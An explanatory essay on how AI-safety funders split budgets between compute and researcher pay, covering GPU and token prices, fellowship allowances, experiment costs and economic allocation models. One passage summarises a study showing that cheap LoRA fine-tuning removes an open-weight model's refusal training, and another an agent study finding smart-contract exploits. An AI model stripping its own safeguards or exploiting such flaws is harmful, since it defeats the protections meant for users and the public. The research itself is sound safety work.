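# Compute spending versus researcher salaries in existential-risk research funding

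## What are funders choosing between?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Advanced artificial intelligence is one possible source. The EA Forum's *AI safety* page defines the field of AI safety as studying and reducing existential risks from advanced AI. AI companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropic donors fund much of the rest.

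Most donor funding for research goes to people and compute. Compute means paid computing resources: time on rented or owned GPUs (the chips that most AI models run on), fine-tuning (further training an existing model on chosen examples), and calls to AI models, which companies bill by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. The full cost of a researcher is the salary plus benefits, office, management and other overhead, but excludes compute so that funders can compare the two.

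Many funders pay for both compute and salaries. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a call for technical proposals. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited requests for anything from quick grants for API credits (prepaid calls to a company's AI model) to seed money for new organisations. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists grant money, office space and compute as separate kinds of support, and applicants may ask for any combination.

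Coefficient Giving expects to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main backer, Good Ventures, according to its recruiting appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. That would pay for 20,000 experiments at $50,000 each. A funder of this size can afford an expensive experiment, so the argument is over what else the money could have paid for.

### What an experiment consists of

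In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers credits for its fine-tuning service. One example it gives is whether researchers can train a model to be better at defending computer systems while barely improving it at attacking them. The skills that let a model find and patch a weakness also help an attacker exploit it, but some skills, such as detecting an intrusion, may help defenders much more than attackers.

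To find out, a researcher could download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy) and test it on a set of defence tasks and a set of attack tasks. The researcher could then fine-tune it on examples of detection and patching and repeat both tests. If the defence score rises a lot and the attack score hardly moves, the idea has some support. A second copy, fine-tuned on attack skills, would give a useful comparison.

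Researchers pay for chip time each time they fine-tune a model and for tokens each time they test it. One run can mislead, so a careful researcher repeats the experiment from several random starting points, then on a second model, then on a larger one, because a result that holds only for small models may be of little use. A pilot that costs a few dollars can therefore grow into a project that costs thousands, even if no money is wasted.

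For this work to reduce extinction risk, the method has to work on strong models, developers have to adopt it, attackers must not be able to undo it with cheap fine-tuning of their own, and cyberattacks have to be a real route to catastrophe. Effective altruists call a chain of conditions like this a theory of change.

### The objection to large compute bills

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. It is best known for its focus on cost-effectiveness, so some people in it have started to ask at what level of compute spending, if any, AI safety research stops counting as effective altruism.

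A sceptic can grant that saving humanity from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) would be worth almost any amount of money, but few single experiments come with a direct theory of change. For a $10 experiment, a general belief that the line of research is good is enough. An experiment that costs $5,000 or $10,000 uses as much as, or more than, a committed donor might give in a year through a group like Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. That is also roughly the cost of saving a life, which GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates at about $5,500 through malaria nets. For experiments that cost $20,000 to $50,000, the sceptic would like to hear what kind of discovery could justify the expense.

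These figures mean little without a time period. Spending $50,000 on compute once a year adds modestly to the cost of a research post. Spending it every month comes to $600,000 a year, and one such experiment a week comes to $2.6 million. The faster end of this range alarms the sceptic, because compute spending there can exceed a high annual salary in a month or even days. Thinking Machines Lab caps its grants at $50,000 in credits, so the top of the sceptic's scale is about what one company thinks a good outside project might need in total.

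The sceptic's second complaint is that an individual experiment may get much less scrutiny than a new job does, or none. Before an organisation advertises a job, somebody has usually thought about which job most needs doing, so the sceptic is fairly happy to fund a year of a person's full-time work and trust that some good will come of it.

I think this complaint is half right — or rather, its force depends on the size of the bill.

 

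An employer hires a researcher largely for their judgement about which experiments to run, so vetting the researcher is an indirect way of vetting the experiments. That is good enough when an experiment costs $100, but much less reassuring when a researcher can commit more money in a week than they earn in a year. Reviewing each experiment, however, takes staff time. Coefficient Giving wrote in its appeal that it closed a request for proposals so that its staff could spend their time seeking out people to fill critical gaps. Grantmakers that short of time can't read a justification for every $5,000 run.

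### Replies to the objection

One reply is that there is no obvious reason to single out compute. A researcher's annual salary is larger than any of the sums on the sceptic's scale, and the full cost of employing the researcher is higher. If spending $50,000 on compute needs a theory of change, paying the salary should need one too.

This seems correct as a reply to the figures themselves, but it doesn't settle the matter. The sceptic can point to teams that spend $50,000 on compute in a few weeks, and for those teams compute is the larger cost. So the disagreement is partly factual, about how much research teams spend.

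A stronger version says that hardly any project is worth doing without a $10,000 compute bill and not worth doing with one. Some simple algebra shows why. Let V be the value of a project, H the cost of the people and C the cost of the compute. Let b be the funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The compute bill changes the verdict only if the project clears the bar on the cost of people alone and misses it on the total:

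bH ≤ V < b(H + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that a project's salaries cost $200,000 and its compute costs $10,000. The compute cost changes the funding decision only if the project's value, V, falls between $200,000 and $210,000, a band 5% wide. Nobody can estimate the value of safety research anywhere near that precisely. A project that looks good at $200,000 will look good at $210,000, and a funder who has real doubts at $210,000 should probably have had doubts about the salaries.

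The argument has two limits, though. First, the band widens as C grows. With $600,000 of compute and the same people, the project has to be worth four times as much to clear the bar. Second, the algebra treats the project as a package that a funder takes or leaves, which it often isn't. If a team could learn nearly as much from a $2,000 version of the experiment, the other $8,000 has to be justified by what it adds, however good the project is as a whole.

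Other people go further than the sceptic and would give very little philanthropic money to compute-heavy experiments. They argue that AI companies already run many of them and that they don't address the fundamental obstacles to alignment. One such obstacle is the hypothesised "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities at some point spread rapidly to new domains but its good behaviour does not. If the hypothesis is right, reassuring results from today's models may be weak evidence that later, more capable models will be safe.

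If experiments can't help, the salaries of the people who run them are wasted too, and may well be the larger waste. A funder who accepts this argument has reason to pay theorists or leave technical research altogether, but not to keep the experimental team and trim its compute.

### Why the next dollar matters

The comparison with malaria nets needs some care. GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs donors' money to those that do the most good per dollar. Its top charities have well-studied costs per outcome, so people use them as benchmark charities when judging other giving.

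A funder with money left to give needs to know what the next dollar will do, which economists call the marginal effect. The average effect of the dollars already spent can be a poor guide to it. For example, a team might buy compute $10,000 at a time. The first $10,000 pays for the basic experiment, the second for a repeat on a larger model, and the third for some variations that might be interesting. The units of good in the table are invented.

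| Slice of compute | Good done by this slice | Average per slice so far |
|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Second $10,000 | 4 | 7 |
| Third $10,000 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a benchmark charity does 2 units of good with $10,000. The team's average over three slices is 5 units, which looks excellent, but the third slice did only 1 unit. The charity would have done twice as much with that money, so the funder should have stopped at $20,000. The quantity in the middle column is called marginal cost-effectiveness, and funders should compare it with the funding bar.

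Returns don't always diminish steadily, because some experiments produce no useful results below a certain size. If an experiment needs $50,000 to work at all, a funder who stops at $40,000 gets nothing for the money. In such cases, it makes sense to treat the whole experiment as the unit of funding.

The same caution applies to GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life. GiveWell describes it as an estimated average for the funding it directed to nets from 2022 to 2024, so it isn't quite the cost of saving the next life. The top charities also aren't necessarily the best alternative. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that $303 million, or 71% of the funds it directed that year, went to other programmes, and GiveWell tells donors to its All Grants Fund that some of these may be much more cost-effective than the top charities. A donor making this comparison may therefore face a higher bar for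 cost-effectiveness than the $5,500 figure suggests.

The value of a donor's next dollar also changes as other people give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Only some of that would reach AI safety, but if other donors fund the best projects, the next dollar goes to a weaker one.

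### Compute against salaries, and research against other charity

The dispute mixes two questions that a funder can answer separately. The first is how to divide a research budget between compute and people. The second is whether to fund research at all, rather than malaria nets or something else.

The comparison with malaria nets bears only on whether to fund research, not on compute in particular, because it applies to every dollar in the budget. If nets save a life for $5,500, a researcher whose full cost is $200,000 a year has to do as much good each year as saving about 36 people. Anyone who accepts that cost but objects to $50,000 of compute must believe that the last dollar spent on compute produces less useful research than the last dollar spent on salaries. This may well be true of a team that chooses its experiments carelessly, but the evidence has to come from how the team works.

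Whether a team divides its budget well between compute and salaries is a separate question from whether it is worth funding. A team could divide its budget perfectly and still be a worse use of money than malaria nets because its research produces nothing useful, while a team that wastes a third of its compute could still be well worth funding.

Dividing a research budget between compute and salaries is easier than choosing between research and malaria nets, because compute and salaries both produce research. A funder can ask a team what it would do with another $100,000 of compute, and what it would do with another colleague for part of a year, and compare the answers without any view on how likely extinction is. To compare research with nets, the funder has to estimate how far the research lowers the risk and how much that is worth, and reasonable people differ enormously on both.

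Policy advocacy, like nets, competes with compute and salaries for funding. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, a research group that wanted to know where "the next dollar or FTE" would most reduce the risk from AI (an FTE is one full-time worker). The review's first key finding is that policy advocacy and communication aimed at getting measures adopted are neglected. So a donor who cares only about existential risk might conclude that the next dollar should go to neither compute nor researchers.

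The first question depends on who is giving. A grantmaker with a fixed budget for technical safety research mostly chooses between compute and people, because somebody else has already decided that the money will go to research. A person with $5,000 of their own to give has made no such commitment and could fund the nets instead.

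## What do compute and researchers cost, and how are budgets split?

Researchers can rent chips by the hour or pay an AI company by the token to use its models. In 2026, the prices of these two options moved in opposite directions. Researchers' pay varies even more, from trainee stipends of around $5,000 a month to engineering salaries of $350,000 a year.

### Renting chips

Compute prices are usually compared using the hourly rent for one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals from specialist AI cloud companies was $2.74, while the median rate advertised by 34 providers was $3.53. The two samples differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the discount a buyer can negotiate. A small research group that rents at the posted price will probably pay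 closer to $3.53.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* provides a longer record of GPU prices. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, combines prices from many providers into one index and also surveys customers about what they pay. The ranges below cover the middle half of the prices it collected.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
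| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite index hardly moved between October 2025 and March 2026, but the chip rental market tightened considerably. On-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour with no commitment, sold out in February. The price of one-year contracts rose nearly 40%, from about $1.70 to $2.35 an hour.

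SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains how a posted price can stay flat through a shortage. On-demand providers change their prices only when nearly all their machines are busy or too many are idle, so for long stretches only availability changes. A grantee can therefore have the money for an experiment but nowhere to run it. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or similar H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left.

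Demand for chips jumped, so H100 rents did not fall after Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, although most people in the industry had expected them to. Coding agents and video generators used enormous amounts of computing, and better open-weight models gave more companies a reason to rent chips. Memory prices rose so sharply that some operators delayed or abandoned new servers. AI companies also renewed their leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

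H100s usually come eight to a server. At $2.35 an hour per GPU, a one-year contract for a server costs about $165,000, compared with $119,000 at the October 2025 rate. A lab that waited those five months to sign paid about $46,000 more for the same server. Providers typically want a quarter of the contract price in advance, which is awkward for a group whose grant arrives in instalments.

A contract also makes sense only for a team that keeps its chips busy. In January 2026, the last month before on-demand chips sold out, the middle of the price range was $2.60 an hour on demand and about $1.78 on contract. A contract charges for every hour, used or not, so it saved money only if the team used the chips for more than about 68% of the year (1.78/2.60). A team that runs experiments in bursts and thinks in between would probably use them less than that.

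Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rental prices were still up on the year at the end of November. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks, so the shortage may be easing. For a rough budget, $3 an hour seems reasonable for now.

### Buying tokens

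AI companies charge more for output tokens (the text the model writes) than for input tokens (the text a researcher sends to the model). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model for technical work. That model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50, the same prices OpenAI lists for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

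Phillips reports that token prices fell sharply in 2026 because of cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. But a researcher who always uses Anthropic's best public model now pays 60% more per token than a year ago. In late 2025 that model was Claude Opus 4.5, at $5 and $25 after a two-thirds price cut, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. The current model is much better, but an experiment that uses the same number of tokens costs more.

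A task may not use the same number of tokens on a newer model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens, so the price of a finished task can fall faster than the price of a token. Many tasks also don't need the best model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model, and that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

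Safety researchers can use cheap models for some tasks, such as debugging an experiment or sorting through transcripts. But to find out whether the strongest models deceive the people who oversee them, someone has to pay to test those models.

Suppose a researcher runs Fable 5.2 ten times on each of a hundred tasks, using 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per attempt. The thousand attempts use 50 million input tokens, which cost $400, and 10 million output tokens, which cost another $400, for a total of $800.

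If the model works as an agent, taking many steps on each task, and uses a hundred times as many tokens, the bill at the same prices is $80,000. The actual bill would be lower, because agents keep rereading the same material and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text its system has stored from an earlier step. SemiAnalysis, which used billions of tokens in a single week in early 2026, paid an average of about $5 per million. At that rate, the $5,000 at which the sceptic starts asking questions buys a billion tokens.

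Researchers can't always buy access to the model they want to study. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. A team running the earlier experiment on defensive and offensive hacking skills would probably need to apply for Anthropic's verification programme as well as pay for the tokens, or use an open-weight model instead.

### Paying people

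Survival and Flourishing Corp, a small organisation that runs grant rounds mostly aimed at existential risk, is offering $250,000 to $350,000 for each of two engineering jobs and $100,000 to $150,000 for a product manager, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These aren't research posts, so they are only a rough guide to researcher salaries, but research nonprofits hire engineers from much the same pool.

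Pay for newcomers gives some idea of the least that AI companies pay researchers. Anthropic's four-month safety research fellowship, which accepts promising technical people regardless of previous experience, pays $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 annualized. Experienced permanent staff presumably earn a good deal more. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic, so a nonprofit that wants to hire a strong fellow may well be competing with the company.

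Assuming for illustration that overhead adds 30%, an engineer with a $300,000 salary costs $390,000 a year. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the same money would rent about 16 H100s, or two full servers, continuously for a year.

### What some published experiments cost

Published experiments cost anywhere from a couple of hundred dollars to six figures. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) is near the low end. It tested how easily someone could remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The work took one GPU and less than $200, and afterwards the largest model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

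This result cost very little money, and it was useful because it gave people deciding whether to release a model's parameters a reason to assume that others can remove its refusals.

Testing a model through a company's API can cost more than fine-tuning a small one. Anthropic fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian worked on *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025). Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a flaw in one can let a thief take the money. One part of the project tested agents in simulation on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 to a thief, and the API calls cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

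Under the 2026 terms, Anthropic would give one fellow about $60,000 for compute over four months, and the GPT-5 scan would use 6% of that. The fellow's stipend over the same period is about $67,000, so the researchers' time was by far the larger expense for this part of the project.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can need much more compute. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. They released the results free so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the work. The project took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

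The team reported how much computing it used but not the cost, which can be roughly estimated. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the project used about a fifth of that, or 6.3 × 10²². An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the project would need about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 at $2.74 an hour. Google used its own chips and won't have paid this price. The estimate also leaves out storage, which could be a large expense because the team saved about 20 pebibytes (20 million gibibytes) of intermediate data.

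Even $120,000 is about six months' salary for an engineer at the bottom of Survival and Flourishing Corp's range, and the paper had ten authors. So a project can spend six figures on compute without compute being its main cost.

These figures probably understate the cost of compute, however. A paper tends to report the cost of the successful run, but the team may have spent several times as much on pilots, bugs and failed ideas. A funder who relies on published costs will probably budget too little.

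### How fellowships divide the money

Fellowships make it easy to compare spending on pay and compute because they advertise both. MATS, a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, offered each fellow in its summer 2026 cohort a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks. In autumn, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 of compute a month. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and will pay for up to $16,000 of compute a month on technical tracks, or up to $8,000 on non-technical ones.

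The table treats 12 weeks as three months and converts Anthropic's weekly stipend to a monthly one.

| Programme | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute per dollar of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0.80 |
| Anthropic fellows, May and July 2026 | $16,700 | about $15,000 | $0.90 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $1.60 |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | $6,400 | up to $8,000 | up to $1.25 |
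| MATS, winter 2027, technical | $6,400 | up to $16,000 | up to $2.50 |

The MATS compute budget for a technical fellow rose in two steps from $4,000 a month in the summer to as much as $16,000, while the stipend rose by 28%. At $2.74 an hour per H100, $4,000 a month would rent two H100s around the clock, and $16,000 would rent eight, the equivalent of a whole server.

A fellow doing non-technical work such as governance can spend more on compute than MATS pays in stipend, even though they may have no model to train. Much of that money presumably goes to AI models that help with the research.

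A technical fellow at MATS and a fellow at Anthropic can spend almost the same amount on compute, $16,000 and $15,000 a month. The ratio of compute to pay in the last column is nearly three times as high at MATS because Anthropic pays its fellows 2.6 times as much. The difference in ratios comes almost entirely from pay, so it doesn't show that MATS fellows do much more compute-heavy work.

Stipends understate the cost of a fellow, too. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, and its summer programme gave each fellow a dedicated research manager. Mentors spend time on fellows that they could have spent on their own research. If these extras cost k dollars for every dollar of stipend, the ratio of compute to full cost is

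r / (1 + k)

where r is the ratio in the table. Should the extras cost as much as the stipend, which doesn't seem far-fetched with housing in Berkeley or London, k is 1 and the highest ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25. The non-technical ratio falls to about 0.6, and people become the larger cost again.

MATS's winter figures are budget limits, and actual spending may be lower because some fellows will have projects that need very little.

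### Compute in larger grants

Larger grants are rarely divided so neatly, but funders sometimes pay for compute separately. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a three-year grant of $2,587,634 for Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy compute. Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, shares the compute with his graduate students and other university affiliates.

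The grant works out at about $863,000 a year, enough to rent 36 H100s continuously at $2.74 an hour each. This isn't extravagant for a whole lab. A technical MATS fellow who used the full allowance all year would spend $192,000, so the grant would cover between four and five such fellows. The lab may also have other sources of compute, such as university machines or credits from AI companies, so the grant is only a lower limit on what it uses.

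Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, has a much smaller compute grant relative to its size. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $600,000 from Coefficient Giving for a compute budget in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October. The compute grant is less than 3% of the general support.

Epoch can also spend general support on compute, so this comparison doesn't show the share of its budget that goes on compute. It suggests that funders' records will miss a lot of compute spending, because a database entry for an unrestricted grant doesn't show how much went on chips, tokens or pay.

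This matters more as grants get bigger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reported that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

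Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, apparently because it combines two Coefficient Giving funds with a somewhat different scope. The trend is the same with either figure.

Coefficient Giving has also been encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for larger compute budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and a new alignment research organisation called Resolution received $160 million. Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't break down either sum between staff and compute.

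If a lab doubles both its compute budget and its salary bill, the ratio between them stays the same, but the research it gets for the money may change a good deal. Doubling the compute budget buys twice the chip time at a given price. Raising the same researchers' pay adds no working hours, but it helps if it attracts better researchers or keeps people who would otherwise leave for an AI company.

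### Does the usual split tell a funder what to do?

On these figures, the sceptic is right that compute can easily cost more than a junior researcher's pay. A trainee spending the MATS compute limit of $16,000 a month would use up the sceptic's $50,000 in just over three months, though that is still far slower than the pace that alarmed the sceptic.

The people who chose these budgets are experienced and know more about the work than an outside donor does. Their choices are some evidence that the usual split is sensible, but not much.

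The people who set the budgets don't seem to have settled on how much to spend on compute relative to researchers. MATS went from $0.80 of compute per dollar of stipend to as much as $2.50 within three consecutive cohorts. If the winter limit is about right for technical fellows, the summer budget was probably much too small, unless the work changed a lot in between. It may have, because researchers now hand more of their work to AI agents, which use a lot of tokens. Prices alone can't easily explain the rise, since H100 contract prices went up by about 40% over the winter and many tokens got cheaper.

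Trainees' low pay also inflates the MATS ratio of compute to pay. People accept a modest stipend partly because they get training, mentors and a good chance of a job afterwards. A laboratory that applied the same ratio to a senior researcher on $300,000 a year would give that person $750,000 of compute. The researcher might have an excellent use for that much compute, but a ratio based on stipends for a 12-week programme is not evidence of it.

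The budgets are also not independent evidence, because similar budgets at different organisations may partly reflect one funder's opinion. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion of expected AI safety giving in 2026, with some money counted twice, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. When a funder that large encourages its grantees to spend more on compute, compute budgets will rise across much of the field.

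Nobody sees what the same researchers would have achieved with a different budget split. A fellow who writes a good paper on $16,000 of compute a month might have written it on $8,000, or written a far better one on $30,000. Comparing the autumn and winter MATS cohorts won't settle this, because the fellows, mentors and available AI models will all have changed. MATS could start to find out by choosing at random which technical fellows get the higher limit, then having reviewers judge the work without knowing which limit each fellow had.

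## How should a fixed budget be divided between compute and people?

Until somebody runs a trial like that, a funder can get a partial answer from the standard economic theory of how factories divide their spending between machines and workers. To apply it to a research team, the funder needs to know how much compute and researchers each add to the team's output and how easily one can replace the other.

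### The last dollar on each input

A fixed budget produces the most research when the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on people. If the last dollar of compute adds more, the team can get more research by moving money from salaries to compute. Each move makes compute less scarce and people scarcer, so the difference shrinks. Once it reaches zero, moving money in either direction reduces the amount of research the team produces.

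In symbols, let K be the amount of compute and r the price of one unit. Let L be the number of researcher-years and w the full cost of each. The team's research output is F(K, L), and its spending, rK + wL, has to equal its budget, B. Write F_K for the output that one more unit of compute would add with the same people, and F_L for the output that one more researcher-year would add with the same compute. A dollar buys 1/r units of compute, so it adds F_K/r. A dollar spent on people adds F_L/w. At the best split these are equal:

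F_K / r = F_L / w

For example, if a GPU-hour costs $3 and a researcher-year costs $250,000, the last researcher-year should add about 83,000 times as much research as the last GPU-hour.

### A million-dollar example

To get actual numbers out of the rule, a funder needs a formula for output. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here γ (gamma) is an elasticity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly research output responds to compute. If γ is 0.3, 10% more compute with the same people produces about 3% more research. Doubling both compute and people doubles output.

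With this formula, F_K is γF/K and F_L is (1−γ)F/L. Putting them into the rule gives

γF / (rK) = (1−γ)F / (wL)

F cancels, which leaves rK/(wL) = γ/(1−γ). So the team should spend a share γ of its budget on compute and the rest on people. Prices don't affect these shares. If chips get cheaper, the team buys more of them but spends the same amount.

Suppose a team has $1 million, each researcher costs $250,000 a year, and γ is 0.3. The best split is $300,000 of compute and 2.8 researchers. The table compares it with other splits.

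| Share spent on compute | Compute | Researchers | Output, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | 3.9 | 56% |
| 10% | $100,000 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 20% | $200,000 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 30% | $300,000 | 2.8 | 100% |
| 40% | $400,000 | 2.4 | 98% |
| 50% | $500,000 | 2.0 | 92% |
| 60% | $600,000 | 1.6 | 83% |

A team that spends only 10% of its budget on compute is clearly spending too little on it, since its last dollar of compute adds nearly four times as much output as its last dollar of salary. Yet the team produces only about 14% less than it would at the best split, because the gain from moving each further dollar to compute shrinks as the team approaches that split. Output barely changes when compute's share is between 20% and 40%.

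So a funder doesn't need to know γ exactly. One who knows only that it is between 0.2 and 0.4 can spend 30% on compute and lose less than 3% of output at worst. Rounding to a whole number of researchers also loses little, since three researchers and $250,000 of compute produce 99% of the best possible output.

A loss of 14% still isn't trivial, since it is equivalent to throwing away about $140,000 of the million.

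### When one input can't easily replace the other

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that compute and people can replace each other to a moderate degree. In practice the degree varies. A week of hard thought may lead a researcher to one decisive experiment that replaces ten exploratory ones, and a researcher with plenty of chips can try every setting instead of working out which is best. But if nobody can predict how a large model will behave, even a very clever team has to run it to find out.

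The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If people become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a team that spends its money well raises its ratio of compute to people by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, such as one rider per bicycle.

A more general formula, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", lets σ take any of these values:

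F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The ratio F_K/F_L now equals (γ/(1−γ)) · (L/K)^(1/σ), and the rule requires it to equal the price ratio r/w. Solving for K/L and multiplying by r/w gives the ratio of compute spending to spending on people:

rK / (wL) = (γ/(1−γ))^σ · (w/r)^(σ−1)

When σ is 1, the last term disappears, leaving the Cobb-Douglas answer. Otherwise the split also depends on w/r, which rises when compute gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, the exponent σ − 1 is positive and cheaper compute takes a larger share of spending, because the team buys enough extra compute to outweigh the lower price. If σ is below 1, compute's share falls. The team has little use for extra chips without extra people to run experiments on them, so it puts much of the saving into salaries.

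In every row of the next table, the best split at today's prices is still $300,000 of compute and 2.8 researchers. Only σ differs.

| σ | Output lost by spending 10% on compute | Best compute share if the price of compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% |
| 1 | 14% | 30% |
| 2 | 7% | 46% |

The finding that small errors do little harm therefore depends on σ. If compute and researchers only work in fixed proportions, $100,000 of compute supports a third of the planned research, and the additional researchers have no compute to use. If the two are good substitutes, the additional researchers can mostly make up for the missing compute.

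Funders also need to know σ to respond to changes in compute prices. When compute becomes more expensive, its best share of the budget rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. For example, one-year H100 contract prices rose about 40% over the winter. A 40% rise would move the best compute share from 30% to 38% if σ is 0, but to 23% if σ is 2.

### An estimate from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated both numbers using 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 for two standard tasks, recognising what is in a photograph and locating the objects in it. They compared each model's improvement over earlier models with the compute it used and the strength of the team that built it.

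The strength of a research team is hard to measure. Besiroglu and his co-authors trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal from its authors' track records. The network compressed all the information about the authors into a single number, which became the study's measure of research talent.

With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more research talent with 0.28% to 0.30%. These figures add up to less than 1, so doubling both inputs would less than double progress. That affects how large the budget should be, but the best split depends only on the ratio of the compute figure to the talent figure. On the lower pair of estimates, compute's share of the budget is 0.145/(0.145 + 0.278), or 34%. Across all versions of the analysis, the share ranged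 from 29% to 44%.

That is a lot by the standards of other sciences. American universities spend about 4% of their research money on equipment and software, and even physics departments spend only about 15%.

The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, so the Cobb-Douglas formula seems to fit. If it does, the range of 29% to 44% for the best compute share is precise enough in practice, because a team that spends 36% on compute would lose only slightly more than 1% of its output if the best share were at either end of the range.

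It is less clear that the result holds outside computer vision. Output here means accuracy on a benchmark, and a larger model trained for longer tends to be more accurate even without new ideas from the team. But safety researchers often want to understand why a model behaves as it does, and there is no reason to expect a bigger training run to increase that understanding at the same rate as accuracy. Research talent here means whatever predicts citations, which may miss much of what makes a team good.

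### What four AI companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ at AI companies to learn whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If compute and researchers are strong complements, a sudden supply of artificial researchers would mostly be idle for lack of compute.

They assumed that companies divide their research budgets sensibly at current prices. In that case, the CES formula implies

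ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

So σ is the slope of a line. If staff become 10% more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by raising its compute per employee by much more than 10%, σ is well above 1. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The slope was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

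They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the frontier. As a company's best models grow, its experiments may have to grow too, because a result from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one. If a company has ten times the compute but its models take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The number of experiments is therefore proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for training. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that frontier experiments and researchers only work in fixed proportions.

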